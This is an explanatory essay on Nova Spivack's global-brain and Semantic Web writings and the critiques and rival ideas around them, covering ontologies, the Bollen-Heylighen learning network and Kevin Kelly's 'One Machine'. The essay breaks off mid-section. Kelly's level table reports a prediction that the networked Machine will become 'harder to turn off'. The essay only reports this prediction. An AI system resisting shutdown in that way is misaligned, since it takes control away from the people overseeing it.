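# Nova Spivack's "Minding the Planet" essays on the global brain

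## The essays and the earlier idea of a global brain

The American Internet entrepreneur Nova Spivack gave the title "Minding the Planet" to a blog and to two long essays, from 2004 and 2006, about the future of intelligence on Earth. The essays discuss the global brain, the idea that people, computers and the links between them form one planet-wide system that processes information as a brain does. Spivack called the system's activity the global mind. In autumn 2008 he extended the argument in a third essay, a reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly.

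Spivack tied the idea to the Semantic Web, a technology that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, proposed as an addition to the Web for software to use. The code of an ordinary Web page specifies how a browser should display the words, but not what they mean. In *Consciousness and Technology* (Van Nuys, 2008), Spivack explained the remedy using the example of a news article. A program cannot distinguish the name of a company from the name of a person, so authors or their tools add standard labels that identify each. Software that can read the labels can then work with the content without understanding English.

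### Spivack and the texts

The title "Minding the Planet" is older than Spivack's blog. In his 2006 rewrite of *Minding the Planet*, Spivack recalled visiting his grandfather, the management writer Peter Drucker, in the late 1980s. Spivack was then a philosophy student with a special interest in artificial intelligence, and he brought a book manuscript with the same title about how the Internet would make higher forms of collective intelligence possible. Drucker read it and told him that he would someday write this book. Both understood that the manuscript was not yet that book, and no publisher accepted it.

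Spivack worked for artificial intelligence and supercomputing companies, including Kurzweil and Thinking Machines. In 1994, according to a biography by the Lifeboat Foundation, he co-founded EarthWeb, one of the first commercial Internet ventures, and he took it public in 1998. Around 2003 he started Radar Networks to build products on the Semantic Web, so his forecasts for that technology were also forecasts for his company's market. He was open about this, and the 2006 essay presents Radar Networks as one of the firms about to solve the shortage of usable tools. By 2008 he had also studied Tibetan Buddhism formally for about twenty years, and he considered Western science some 2,500 years behind Eastern thinkers on consciousness. That belief influenced the later essays more than the first.

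| Date | Text | Occasion | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | "From Semantic Web to Global Mind" | A draft for readers of the blog to review | The Internet resembles a brain, and the Semantic Web will make it resemble one more closely |
| November 2006 | "The Meaning and Future of the Semantic Web" | An introduction for non-technical readers, in place of the unfinished book | The Semantic Web lays the groundwork for a global mind whose consciousness is humanity |
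| By 1 November 2008 | "How to Build the Global Mind" | A reply to Kelly's call for evidence of a global superorganism | The planetary system is already dimly conscious through its people, and groups need a shared picture of themselves |
| 31 October 2008 | Interview with the psychologist David Van Nuys | A podcast on consciousness and technology | The Internet without people is not a global brain |

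The full 2006 essay is on the Lifeboat Foundation's site. Passages of the 2004 and 2008 essays survive on the sites of readers who quoted them, often at length.

### Brain, mind and consciousness from 2004 to 2008

In 2004 Spivack divided the planetary system much as one divides a computer. The Internet's hardware was the brain, and the activity in it, made up of "the software, humans and data", was the mind. The entrepreneur Rajesh Jain copied this passage into Emergic's *Semantic Web to Global Mind* (2004), along with a scheme of four layers: the Internet as the operating system, the Web as the data, XML (a standard way to describe the structure of data) as the syntax, and the Semantic Web as the layer for knowledge and reasoning. In the scheme, people are just one sort of information processor among billions, and the intelligence comes from the traffic.

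In the June 2004 version of *Minding the Planet*, Spivack treated the invention of writing as the nearest precedent for machine-readable statements of meaning. Writing had let people store and share information outside their heads, and these statements would let them do the same with the knowledge needed to interpret it. In his account, no planner would have to direct the result. In a passage that appears on Wirearchy, a blog about networked work, he pointed to John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a few local rules produce elaborate patterns that nobody designed.

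Spivack also asked whether the flow of information on the Web, viewed from space through a suitable sensor, would look like a functional brain scan. Joscelyne, in *Spivack on metalanguage*, recommended the essay but admitted that he generally distrusted analogies between the Web and the brain. The scan comparison is a good example of why, since a map of electricity use or road traffic would also show shifting patches of activity.

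By November 2006 Spivack had reassigned the roles in his analogy. Software and content now belonged to the brain along with the network, the mind was the state they were in, and people had become the consciousness. He based this on a distinction between intelligence and awareness. He thought that intelligence was mostly information processing, which software can do, but that consciousness was as fundamental as space and time, so no program could produce it, however complex. A Web full of machine-readable knowledge would still need people, because only they could know what it contained. He did not keep the categories entirely separate, since he also wrote that every person on the Internet would be part of the global mind.

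Spivack also moved the date back. In 2004 he wrote that the Internet was "already evolving" into a global brain. In 2006 he wrote that the global mind was "still in the distant future", and that sites such as Wikipedia were islands of intelligence that had only begun to connect. It is hard to tell how literally he meant any of this. He called brain, mind and consciousness "just analogies", but a few lines later suggested that they "may be quite accurate in fact", because systems of very different sizes tend to obey the same basic laws. That reason is weak, because systems can share a basic principle and still be very different kinds of thing. Thermostats and economies, for example, both have feedback loops.

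Two years later, Spivack had added people to his definition of the global brain. He told Van Nuys that neither the Internet alone nor any amount of artificial intelligence would be a global brain, because both lack consciousness, which only people bring. He now defined the brain as the people, content, software and machines together. He called this whole a superorganism, an organism made of organisms, like an ant colony.

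In his essay of the same autumn, Spivack even counted people as hardware. Kelly used the name "One Machine" for all connected computers regarded as a single computer. *Building the One Machine, call for discussion* (Bauwens, 2008) quotes Spivack as writing that human nervous systems still supplied most of its processors. He expected artificial processors to overtake them within 100 to 200 years at most. He was confident enough of the human share to call the superorganism "already conscious", though without much resolution or unity. The P2P Foundation's wiki reproduces that passage under his name in *Towards Healthy Virtual Selves for Collective Groups*.

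The later definition avoids an obvious objection to the first, that nobody has shown a network of machines to be aware of anything. It also applies to far more societies. If a global brain needs only conscious people, stored knowledge and channels between them, the Roman Empire had something like one in its citizens, archives and couriers, and the Internet has only made it faster and larger. Anyone who claims more than that has to identify what turns a well-connected society into a mind.

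### Older answers

Earlier writers had conceived of the global brain in several ways. Francis Heylighen, who researches cybernetics (the study of control and communication in complex systems) at the Free University of Brussels, sorted their ideas by guiding metaphor in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2012). He describes organicists, who regard society as a living body; encyclopedists, who want a universal store of knowledge; and emergentists, who expect a higher level of consciousness to arise from many connected minds.

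Organicism goes back at least to Aristotle, and the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer worked it out in detail. Spencer argued that a society, like an organism, becomes more complex as it grows, that its parts become more dependent on one another, and that it outlives them. But he did not attribute a mind to society. He considered it a fundamental difference that consciousness sits in a small part of the body in higher animals but is spread among all the members of a society. In 2006 and 2008, Spivack also placed consciousness in the individual members, but he still spoke of a global mind.

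Sociologists largely dropped organicism in the twentieth century, partly because it left little room for conflict. Heylighen recalled the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who calmed rebellious plebeians by telling them that the hands should not rise against the rest of the body. The biologist Gregory Stock revived the metaphor for general readers in *Metaman* (1993). His superorganism consists of humanity and its technology, and he compared the spread of railways and communication lines to the growth of arteries and nerves.

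The encyclopedists were more practical. In *World Brain* (1938), the novelist H. G. Wells called for a permanent world encyclopaedia with an index to all human knowledge, which a large staff would keep up to date for everyone to use. He expected this shared "planetary memory" to give humanity a common understanding and purpose, and in the end to dissolve its conflicts. The encyclopaedia would store knowledge, while its human staff and readers would do all the thinking. Heylighen judged Wikipedia to be close to this ideal but still far from an active, autonomous brain. He put the Semantic Web in the same tradition because it orders knowledge by formal categories, much as a library catalogue does.

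Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, held that evolution raises complexity and consciousness together. He considered the human brain its highest product so far and the noosphere, the layer of human thought enveloping the Earth, its next. (Heylighen once credited Teilhard with coining the word, but his later list of sources, Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, describes Teilhard as popularising a term of Vladimir Vernadsky's.) Teilhard believed that as the noosphere tightened, individual minds would join in a kind of super-consciousness. The process would end in what he called the omega point, a final unity that he identified with God. The Vatican suppressed these views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955. Spivack also pictured a thinking planet, but he wrote in 2006 that he did not believe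 a new form of consciousness would emerge when the Web passed some threshold of complexity.

Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, coined the term "global brain" in a 1982 book for a simpler version of Teilhard's philosophy. In an embryo's brain, cells first multiply and then connect, and Russell saw the same two stages in the growth of the world's population and the spread of telecommunications. Because a brain has about ten billion neurons and humanity was approaching ten billion people, he argued that a similar leap might be near. Heylighen noted that the accepted count of neurons had since risen to about 100 billion, so the two numbers no longer match. Even matching numbers would have added little to the argument, because a count of parts cannot explain how or why a new level of organisation comes about.

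Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, had offered a criterion in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), a book whose title pays tribute to Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*. He called it a metasystem transition, in which several systems combine so that a new level of control appears above them. His examples, excerpted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Valentin Turchin’s*, include the first multicellular organisms and the formation of human society. Cells in contact with one another form an animal only if something regulates what they do. Turchin predicted that people would one day connect their nervous systems directly and become parts of a single "superbeing". His criterion is stricter than Spivack's 2008 definition, since billions of people can exchange messages without a new level of control appearing above them.

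Heylighen, who joined Turchin's Principia Cybernetica Project in 1990, pointed out that such transitions are rare in evolution because any cooperative group attracts free riders, who benefit from others' efforts and contribute nothing. Humans waver between solidarity and selfishness, and Heylighen concluded that humanity is not yet a superorganism. He and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a partial remedy. They argued that people in close contact tend to copy the majority, which discourages free riders because they are usually alone, and that groups whose rules favour cooperation will outcompete the rest. Better communication would extend this pressure to ever larger groups. Spivack's defences in 2006 were less developed. He relied on open standards and on the tendency of criminal empires to destroy themselves.

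### A Web that learns from its users

None of this explains how a network of documents could do what a brain does. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen complained that no proposal he had read was very clear on how the network would learn, think or solve problems. So he and his doctoral student Johan Bollen built a small network that could learn.

Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, started from the principle, associated with Donald Hebb, that connections between nerve cells that are active together grow stronger. They replaced cells with pages and activity with visits. Every link from one page to another has a strength, and each page displays its ten strongest links, strongest first. Three rules change the strengths as people browse.

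- **Frequency.** When a user goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- **Transitivity.** When a user goes from A to B and on to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- **Symmetry.** When a user goes from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

This example uses three pages, "cat", "mouse" and "cheese", with invented starting values. The links from cat to mouse and from mouse to cheese both have a strength of 0.9, and the link from cat to cheese has a strength of 0. The cat page shows only its ten strongest links, and the tenth has a strength of 0.8, so the link to cheese is hidden. When a user goes from cat to mouse to cheese, both links on the route rise to 1.9 and the hidden link from cat to cheese rises to 0.5. When a second user takes the same route, the hidden link reaches 1.0, passes the tenth link and appears on the page, so users have created a direct link that no author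 wrote.

The link gains a full point each time a later visitor chooses it. If visitors ignore it, other links overtake it and it drops out of sight, which is how the system discards associations that make little sense. Links that survive can serve as steps in further shortcuts, so a long path may eventually shrink to a single link.

For the test, Bollen and Heylighen took the 150 most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English texts and gave each of the roughly 22,500 possible connections between them a small random strength. They invited Internet users through newsgroups and mailing lists to start at a random word and keep choosing the best association from the list. Two runs drew more than 600 participants each, and people stopped after about ten choices on average. Bollen and Heylighen applied the symmetry rule only in the second run.

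The networks organised themselves quickly. The list for "mind" began with the random words "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After 600 choices across the whole network it began with "thought" and "idea", and after 4,200 with "thought", "idea", "knowledge" and "view". Related words also formed groups, such as one for time ("age", "century", "day") and one for society ("state", "town", "commonwealth"), although none of the rules involved groups. The two runs started three months apart from different random values, and their groups overlapped by 76 per cent.

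The design had a flaw that matters for applying it to the real Web. People tend to pick what they read first, so a link near the top attracts more choices and climbs further. In the first run, almost all paths ended in one cluster of closely linked words, while words outside it got few visits and their links developed little. The symmetry rule eased this, because every strong link into the cluster now produced a weaker one leading out. Bollen and Heylighen considered two runs too small a sample. Their participants were also trying to pick good associations, whereas people on the open Web follow links for many reasons, some unrelated to meaning.

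Heylighen argued that a network with good links can also answer badly worded questions. His example is a dog that keeps licking mirrors. A search for those words finds nothing if the relevant article is about animals touching glass. The article turns up if activation spreads along the links from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching". The 150-word network could do this on a small scale, returning "government" when given "control" and "society". Heylighen kept to the principle in the later simulations he describes in PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain*, where links between people and devices gain weight whenever they prove useful.

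### Influence and resemblance

Much of what Spivack wrote has a precedent in this literature, but the evidence that he drew on it is thin and late. In the October 2008 interview, he traced the global brain back a hundred years or more and named Wells, Teilhard, Russell (the transcriber wrote "Pierre Russell"), Stock and Kelly. This does not show that he had read any of them before he wrote the 1980s manuscript or the 2004 essay. He mentions none of the five in the 2006 essay. Its only reference is a *New York Times* article by John Markoff, published the same month, about entrepreneurs who saw a more intelligent Web coming.

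Kelly clearly influenced the 2008 essay, which Spivack wrote in reply to him. In The Technium's *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, Kelly had argued that the world's connected computers already form one very large machine, and asked what evidence there was that it was becoming something more. The post was out by 24 October 2008, when Make's *Global SuperOrganism* (2008) recommended it as an essay "to freak you out". In The Technium's *The Ninth Transition of Evolution*, Kelly counted Spivack's reply among the most detailed he had received and took up its account of how crowds develop into something more organised.

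It is harder to tell whether Spivack drew on Turchin. In the 2008 essay, Spivack used Turchin's term "metasystem transition" for the step by which separate individuals become a new, larger individual, but the surviving passages do not name Turchin. Spivack also changed the term's meaning by requiring a shared self-image of the group instead of Turchin's new level of control. By 2008, Heylighen and his colleagues had been explaining the term on a public website for over a decade, so Spivack could have found it there or picked it up secondhand.

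No known text by Spivack cites Heylighen, and Heylighen's 2012 review does not mention Spivack. Both wanted a Web that grows more intelligent as people use it, but they disagreed about where its knowledge of meaning should come from. Heylighen wanted the Web to learn meaning from the paths its users took, and expected the result to be more flexible than the formal categories of Berners-Lee's plan, which Spivack used as the basis for his global mind.

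## How machine-readable meaning was to make the Web intelligent

In Spivack's plan, people or their software would record the meaning of Web content in a form that other programs could reason with. In 2004 he called this metalanguage. His definition, which survives in Pearltrees' *From metaphor to model*, is "language about language", by which he meant statements that specify how a program should interpret other statements. For example, a label that identifies a name in a news article as a company's is metalanguage.

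### Four layers and a search for the heart

A medical article can illustrate the four layers of the 2004 scheme. The Internet moves the file from one computer to another. The Web, which Spivack compares to a worldwide file system, gives the article a place in that system. XML divides the article into labelled fields, such as author, title and organ, which turns the file system into a worldwide database. A program can then find every article with "heart" in the organ field, but it has no information about how the heart relates to veins.

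The Semantic Web layer was to supply that information. Its two standard languages are RDF, for stating facts, and OWL, for defining an ontology, which is a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. In the passage that Emergic reproduced, Spivack imagined a medical journal with links from its articles to a medical ontology. A search for the vascular system would also return articles on the heart, because the ontology relates the two. A harder query, for "organs connected to the heart", would return articles on the lungs, liver, kidneys and brain, because the software can follow a chain of relations between concepts.

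The harder query needs more care than Spivack gave it, because someone who knows medicine has to define "connected" before the inference is useful. Blood vessels link the heart to almost every organ, so software that can follow any number of connections would return nearly all of them, while software limited to one step would stop at the great vessels and find no organs.

Spivack's claim that the Web could become intelligent, rather than just easier to search, depended on programs using one another's results. In an excerpt that Joscelyne chose, several software agents work on a single article. One writes a synopsis, another translates the text, another measures the opinions in it, and another reports on its conclusions. They all record their results in open standards, so any later program can use them without being specially programmed to do so. The Web could then become more intelligent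 even if no single program did, because conclusions would accumulate where every program could find them. Errors would accumulate too, since a program that accepts a bad synopsis will build on it.

Spivack wanted to store such annotations outside the documents, in what he called Knowledge Objects, and Radar Networks was developing a platform for them. Three commentators shared his ideas without asking who would write all the metadata. The blogger at Wirearchy welcomed the idea as a more detailed version of an earlier post about how people create meaning by writing and linking online. Rajesh Jain called the essay "fascinating" and quoted it at length without further comment. Joscelyne, who follows the language technology industry, set aside his distrust of brain analogies and recommended the essay mainly as an accessible account of metalanguage in the computing sense.

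### The bet on smart data

By 2006 Spivack was arguing that adding metadata to text "turns out to be less work in the end" than building software that reads ordinary language as well as an adult does. If people attached the meaning to the text, the software could stay simple. He considered software that could read like an adult "really hard" to build because it would need as much knowledge as a human being. The programs of the time could handle only narrow subjects and failed on expressions they had not been trained to handle.

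He called the result smart data. In 2004 he had wanted to store the meaning separately from the data, but now the two would travel together. In both versions, the meaning would be independent of any one program. He compared the Semantic Web to the printing press, saying that printing and the Web had made knowledge cheap to copy and distribute, and the Semantic Web would make it cheap to process. Anyone could consult a distant expert's knowledge through software acting as the expert's proxy. In the nearer term, he promised search in everyday language, automatic filing and a cure for email spam.

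His estimate of the labour leaves out how each approach scales. Every new page needs new tags, so the tagging work grows with the Web. A program that can read is very expensive to build, but its makers can then run it on any number of pages, as the makers of language models later did. Smart data is cheaper for a modest collection that many programs will use for years, such as a drug database. The comparison is much less favourable for the whole Web, unless software does the tagging.

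Spivack soon moderated the position. In a 2007 interview with VentureBeat, he described the Semantic Web as just one piece of the coming Web, alongside statistics, linguistics and the wisdom of crowds. At a conference the following April, he presented it as a compromise between making data smarter and making software smarter, according to The Next Web's *Nova Spivack* (2008).

### What software can work out about Sue

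To show what an ontology looks like, Spivack wrote one in sixteen plain statements and added some facts about a person named Sue Smith. She has a friend called Jane, she is married to Bob, and she works for a company called Acme Inc. Software can derive a further fact in two steps:

1. A marriage is a kind of romantic relationship, so Sue has a romantic relationship with Bob.
2. A romantic relationship is a kind of friendship, so Bob is Sue's friend.

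In Spivack's example, every married couple is also in a romance, and everyone in a romance is also a friend of their partner. Sue and Bob are married, so they also count as friends. A search for Sue's friends would therefore return both Jane and Bob, although Spivack entered only Jane as a friend.

The software cannot yet infer that Sue is Bob's friend. OWL can express that a relation holds in both directions, but none of the sixteen statements does so. Suppose a programmer uses a simple limit of one in OWL for the rule that a person may have only one spouse at a time, and a second source gives Sue's husband as Robert. Because OWL allows one thing to have several names, the software will infer that Bob and Robert are the same man rather than report that Sue has two husbands. This is useful if they are the same man, but a serious error if the second source is about another Sue Smith.

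Sue's date of birth is 1 June 2005, so she was seventeen months old when Spivack published the essay in November 2006, yet her record lists a husband and a job. The ontology allows this. Spivack thought it important that an ontology be unambiguous and consistent, whether or not it matched the reader's view of the world, and Sue's record meets that standard. A minimum age for marriage would catch the mistake, but that age differs between countries and has changed over time, and other mistakes would need other rules. People notice the problem at once because they know that toddlers don't marry or hold jobs. Cyc, an existing ontology, was meant to cover this kind of common sense, but Spivack thought it was so large and complex that only experts could use it.

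Another problem arises when two ontologies define the same term differently, and Spivack gave an example, apparently by accident. Early in the essay, he defined a person as "a human being or a legal entity". In the ontology for Sue, every person is a human, every human is a living thing, and every person must have a gender and exactly one date of birth. A program that treated the two definitions as the same would conclude that Acme Inc., a legal entity, is a living human with a gender and a date of birth.

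Clay Shirky had already described this kind of accident in *The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview* (2003). American law treats corporations as people for the purposes of the First Amendment, so a program could correctly infer that Nike is a person. If someone then linked that conclusion to a medical database, the program would also infer that Nike has kidneys and a bloodstream.

Both definitions of a person are valid, because a database of contracts has to count companies as persons and a database of patients must not. RDF lets each definition have its own Web identifier, which keeps them separate until someone decides how they are related. Spivack warned that matching concepts by name is not enough, because a concept's meaning also depends on its links to all the others in its ontology. He called integrating ontologies "more of an art than a science" and doubted that even the experts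 had figured it out.

### Who would write the tags

"People certainly aren't going to add it all by hand!" Spivack wrote of metadata, and he suggested several other sources. Ordinary forms could produce some of it. When a job-seeker entered past employment, for example, the job site would connect the entries to an employment ontology behind the scenes. Communities could produce more, as Flickr users already did when they labelled photos by subject and place. Software could also analyse and tag texts, but someone had to train it or write its rules, and he judged it too costly for very large collections.

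Spivack had the highest hopes for software that learns from tagged examples. If many pages tag the words "Nova Spivack" as the name of a particular man, a program that finds those words on an untagged page can guess that they refer to him and add the tag. Each tag counts as a vote, and the program chooses the meaning with the most votes. Spivack compared this to the way Google measures a community's opinion of a page. The program would mistake lesser-known people for their famous namesakes unless it also considered the surrounding words.

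The more the program uses the surrounding words, the closer it comes to reading ordinary language, a task that smart data was supposed to make unnecessary. This does not defeat the proposal, because recognising a name is easier than understanding an article, and thousands of other programs can use the tags that one produces. But this reliance on context means the plan could cover the whole Web only if language software improved a good deal.

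Learning from examples also requires a supply of examples, and the plan for getting them was circular. Developers have little reason to write applications for tagged content until there is plenty of it, but people have little reason to tag their content until applications reward them for it. Spivack proposed starting with a community of enthusiasts or professionals who would tag material for their own use. A "killer app" would grow up around it, and other developers would adopt the ontology to reach the content. Flickr makes the first step plausible, since tagging a picture there helps the tagger find it again. But Flickr's tags weren't connected to an ontology, and a photographer gains little from the extra work of connecting them. Spivack admitted that nobody had yet made semantic tagging easy and rewarding enough for ordinary people. He was sure that someone soon would, because "It has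 to be" solved, but his plan's need for a solution was no reason to expect one.

Spivack could point to few applications already in use. One was Yahoo's food site, which he reported was piloting the technology. Dave Beckett (2006) had revealed at a conference that the site held some of its content as RDF, and he thought Spivack slightly exaggerated this news by writing that Yahoo Food was built on the Semantic Web.

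The writer and blogger Cory Doctorow (2001) had argued in *Metacrap* that even a good reward would not produce good metadata. Sellers on eBay have good reason to spell correctly, because they lose bids when buyers cannot find their goods. Yet a search for "plam" turned up nine listings for "Plam Pilots", a misspelling of the Palm Pilot pocket computer. People also describe themselves inaccurately. When the ratings company Nielsen asked families to log their viewing, the logs heavily featured *Masterpiece Theater* and *Sesame Street*, but set-top boxes later showed that families watched much less highbrow programmes. Doctorow was discussing metadata in general, but the Pew Research Center later cited the essay as a criticism of the Semantic Web.

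Spivack's forms and automatic tagging partly address these complaints because they require less work from users, but they do not address Doctorow's complaint that people lie. Metadata helps sellers compete for attention, so some of them will falsify it. Spivack expected software to recognise spam by its meaning, yet a spammer can write semantic tags as easily as anyone else, and can cast thousands of false votes in a system where the most common tag wins. Doctorow put more trust in metadata that people produce unintentionally, such as the links between pages that Google counts. Those links were harder to fake than labels, but they could still be faked.

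### Whose categories would prevail

Honest and careful people may still disagree about categories. In Doctorow's example, a maker of small, environmentally friendly washing machines wants the shared description to list energy consumption first, and a maker of flashy ones wants colour first. Spivack conceded that "nobody wants to use somebody else's worldview instead of their own", but he expected competition to produce agreement anyway. Developers would choose whichever ontology already had the most content, and the others would fade or be mapped to the winners. Competition might even select individual definitions, so that a shared set combined one ontology's definition of a person with another's definition of a company. He acknowledged that the outcome "could be great or it could be a total mess".

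Popularity can establish a standard, but it does not make popular standards compatible with each other. Lawyers may adopt one definition of "person" and doctors another, and software that combines the two would again conclude that Acme, a company, has a birthday. David Weinberger, whose comment on Shirky appears in the collection from the Semantic Web essay, thought that an industry such as insurance might manage to build its own taxonomy. He doubted that such local taxonomies could be combined, because they are tools for particular jobs and not descriptions of the world.

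Beyond the dispute over categories, Shirky had a more basic objection to the Semantic Web, which he called "a machine for creating syllogisms". He argued that everyday statements are rarely true in the strict way that syllogisms need. For example, he lived in Brooklyn, and people in Brooklyn speak with a Brooklyn accent, but it did not follow that he had one. The statement about accents is true only as a generalisation, yet it has the same form as a universal rule. A program that checked each statement against its context would have to check the context too, and so on without end. He gave "friend" as an example of a word that loses its meaning when software forces it into a sharp category, as social networks had already done. Spivack's ontology also forces "friend" into a sharp category, by classing every spouse as a friend.

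Dan Brickley (2003), who worked on RDF at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body responsible for Web standards, replied to Shirky within days. He was puzzled that Shirky thought the project aimed at a single global ontology. Developers were already mixing small vocabularies for calendars, music and personal contacts, often created by people who hadn't known one another, and these vocabularies competed for users. Spivack gave the same Darwinian answer three years later. Brickley added that many RDF applications needed no elaborate rules of inference. He thought software could describe evidence of friendship, such as shared photographs and events, without classifying the friendship itself. His reply removes the need for a global ontology, but only by giving inference a much smaller role than Spivack had planned for it.

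Spivack answered Shirky's criticism in an email to colleagues, which Idehen (2007) quoted on a public W3C mailing list. He was about to appear on a panel moderated by Shirky and asked for statistics that might head off the criticism. He summarised Shirky's position as saying that social tagging is better than inference, and called this "a completely made-up conflict", since the Semantic Web suits tagging and does more than infer. Kingsley Idehen, the head of the software company OpenLink, agreed that user-made tags and formal ontologies could work together. They were probably right, and in the 2006 essay Spivack had already accepted that the early Semantic Web neglected users' contributions. But this compatibility does not solve the problem of the Brooklyn accent, because a program that combines generalisations as if they were universal laws will reach false conclusions wherever the statements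 came from.

### The exchange with O'Reilly

The argument resumed after the website of *The Economist* published an article on 28 August 2007 reporting that the long-promised semantic Web was starting to take shape. Montgomery (2007) forwarded the article to W3C lists, and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly responded to it with a post asking whether the magazine was confused about the term "semantic Web". James Simmons recorded in *not everyone agrees on the details of the semantic Web* that Spivack replied to O'Reilly and several others joined in.

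O'Reilly's general view that year was close to Doctorow's. In a blog post that Lorcan Dempsey quoted, he described the content people knowingly contribute as the small visible part of something much larger, and put "80% of what matters" in the data they contribute without meaning to. On this view, a company can learn a great deal about meaning by watching what users do, without asking anyone to state it. Heylighen's network had worked on the same principle.

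Spivack replied that the Semantic Web was itself about collective intelligence. James Simmons reports in *Nova Spivack on the Semantic Web, Collective Intelligence and Hyperdata* that Spivack proposed "folktologies", ontologies that emerge from a community instead of a committee. These would spread the work of making categories and might make the categories more acceptable. Folktologies still require people to agree on explicit categories, which O'Reilly's implicit data does not. Spivack's scheme for learning from tagged examples came closer to O'Reilly's position, because it would rely mostly on statistics once people had supplied the first examples.

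Spivack also suggested the word "hyperdata" for data with links like those between Web pages. Idehen, writing for OpenLink Software, considered this another name for linked data, and added that nobody needs an ontology to publish data in RDF because ontologies only help people express themselves clearly to many machines at once. Spivack had written in 2006 that without ontologies "there really can be no semantics". Idehen's version is far easier to adopt, since a site can publish the link between Sue and Bob without defining marriage. But a program that finds only the link cannot infer that Bob is Sue's friend, and Spivack had counted on such inferences to make the Web intelligent.

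## How the Web was to gain a self, with people as its consciousness

Spivack planned a Web of machine-readable knowledge, which by itself would have been a very good reference work. He thought it would become a mind only when it had a picture of itself, which he called the collective self.

### From islands of knowledge to a mirror

In 2006 Spivack wrote that the Web already had "islands of intelligence". His best example was Wikipedia, where individual editors, the groups that manage them and the community as a whole all learn. He compared Flickr to the visual system, because its users store images, interpret them and connect them to concepts. He compared Digg, whose users picked out the day's news, to a person's awareness of their surroundings. He wrote that such sites "are thinking", although one could equally say that the users think and the sites store the results.

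Spivack expected the islands to join up in five steps. To illustrate them, suppose that a beekeeper finds her hives dying.

1. Individuals record what they know. The beekeeper keeps her observations in a form that she and her software can search.
2. Individuals connect their knowledge. Her software compares her notes with a neighbour's.
3. Groups record what they know. The local beekeepers' association builds a common record of losses.
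4. Groups connect their knowledge. The association links its record to those of botanists and pesticide regulators.
5. The whole Web represents its knowledge. Anyone can search all of it as one body and see that hives are failing on three continents.

The first four steps produce a better library. Spivack thought that only the fifth would produce a global mind, because it includes the collective self, a representation of what the whole system is doing and thinking. All higher intelligences seemed to him to have something like this and to need it for learning and planning. Once the Web had a collective self, he wrote, a set of cooperating parts would become "a new intelligent whole".

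Spivack explained the idea more fully in 2008, in the excerpts on the P2P Foundation's wiki. He defined a self as a model that draws a boundary and tracks events on both sides of it, so that its owner can measure and plan its own behaviour. He considered dogs and people equally conscious and attributed much of the difference in their intelligence to people's better models of themselves. He also held that the self is an illusion, and welcomed this because it meant engineers could build one for the Web. He thought nobody could build awareness, so people would supply it.

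Spivack proposed a website that would expand on Google Zeitgeist, a list of popular searches, according to a report quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's biography of him. The site would rank the topics, people and events of the moment, run opinion polls, and show statistics about the economy and the environment in close to real time. When Van Nuys suggested that Twitter already did this, Spivack disagreed, saying that Twitter passed messages along without interpreting them. He wanted to see, for instance, how opinion differed between China and the United States.

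A mirror of this kind changes what it shows. A live ranking of topics would favour whatever was already near the top, as Bollen and Heylighen's word network did, and a chart of falling confidence in a bank could start a run on it. Spivack wanted some feedback, because he hoped people who saw the whole would adjust their behaviour to "fit what the whole is trying to do". But a crowd without a self does not yet have a goal, so whoever designed the first mirror would also have to choose one.

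Spivack saw part of this danger in 2006. He wrote that the mirror's function "is simply to reflect", but soon added that it also guides how the system interprets its past and plans its future. Anyone who altered the reflection could therefore redirect the system, which he called programming on a vast scale. He described propaganda as the dishonest kind and public service advertising as a beneficial kind. A pesticide maker that controlled the beekeepers' mirror could rank the dying hives so low that few people noticed them, without falsifying anyone's notes.

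Spivack hoped that communities would run the collective self in a decentralised way, but he expected the many competing pictures of that self to narrow to a few major ones, which would be the obvious targets for manipulation. A global brain can also go wrong without a single manipulator. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) warned that it can adopt misinformation as truth, and that one part of the network can exploit the rest, as spammers and fraudsters do.

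### Kelly's One Machine

Kelly started from the hardware, proposing in an October 2008 post for The Technium that all the computing devices online together form a superorganism with behaviour of its own. He estimated that this One Machine contained a quadrillion chips and used 5 per cent of the world's electricity. He then distinguished four levels, each a bolder claim than the last and a stage he expected the Machine to pass through.

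| Level | Kelly's evidence | Kelly's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| I. Manufactured superorganism | The Machine has a boundary (a device is inside when it is online) and grows by about 66 per cent a year | Its energy use per kilogram will approach that of a living organism |
| II. Autonomous | Data traffic follows a different statistical pattern from telephone calls, which may be a sign of internal feedback | Traffic will increasingly manage itself |
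| III. Autonomous and smart | Google has learned to correct spelling by watching people who spell well | It will learn more languages, answer more questions and become harder to turn off |
| IV. Autonomous and conscious | Almost none; researchers could not explain some malformed packets of data | It will develop a map of itself and a sense of what is outside it |

Kelly guessed that the Machine was just entering level III. To test for level IV, he suggested disturbing the Machine's map of itself and seeing whether the rest of the Machine reacted. He and Spivack both expected such a map, but Kelly would have taken it as a sign that the Machine was conscious, whereas Spivack thought that only the people who looked at the map would be conscious.

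Many readers were unconvinced. In *The One Machine* (2008), a MetaFilter discussion that the user homunculus opened, one commenter applied Kelly's criteria to the ocean, which also has rhythms, stores energy and does things that small bodies of water cannot, such as produce tsunamis. Another doubted that level III was clear enough to test, and said Kelly might as well ask what would prove that some numbers are salty. A third pointed out that Google could not have learned to spell without people, so its spelling was evidence of a human hive rather than an autonomous machine.

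Kelly joined the discussion and asked what measurable evidence would change their minds. One reader would call the Machine smart if it could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, without human guidance. Kelly granted that much depended on definitions but thought waiting for agreement on them would achieve nothing.

The point about spelling is less damaging to Spivack's version, which by 2008 included people in the system. Kelly (2014) later included them too, describing in *Technium Unbound* a superorganism that contained six billion human minds and four billion mobile phones.

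### Crowds, groups and meta-individuals

Spivack posted his answer to Kelly on Twine, his company's website, and homunculus linked to it on 28 October. In it he described three stages in the development of a collective.

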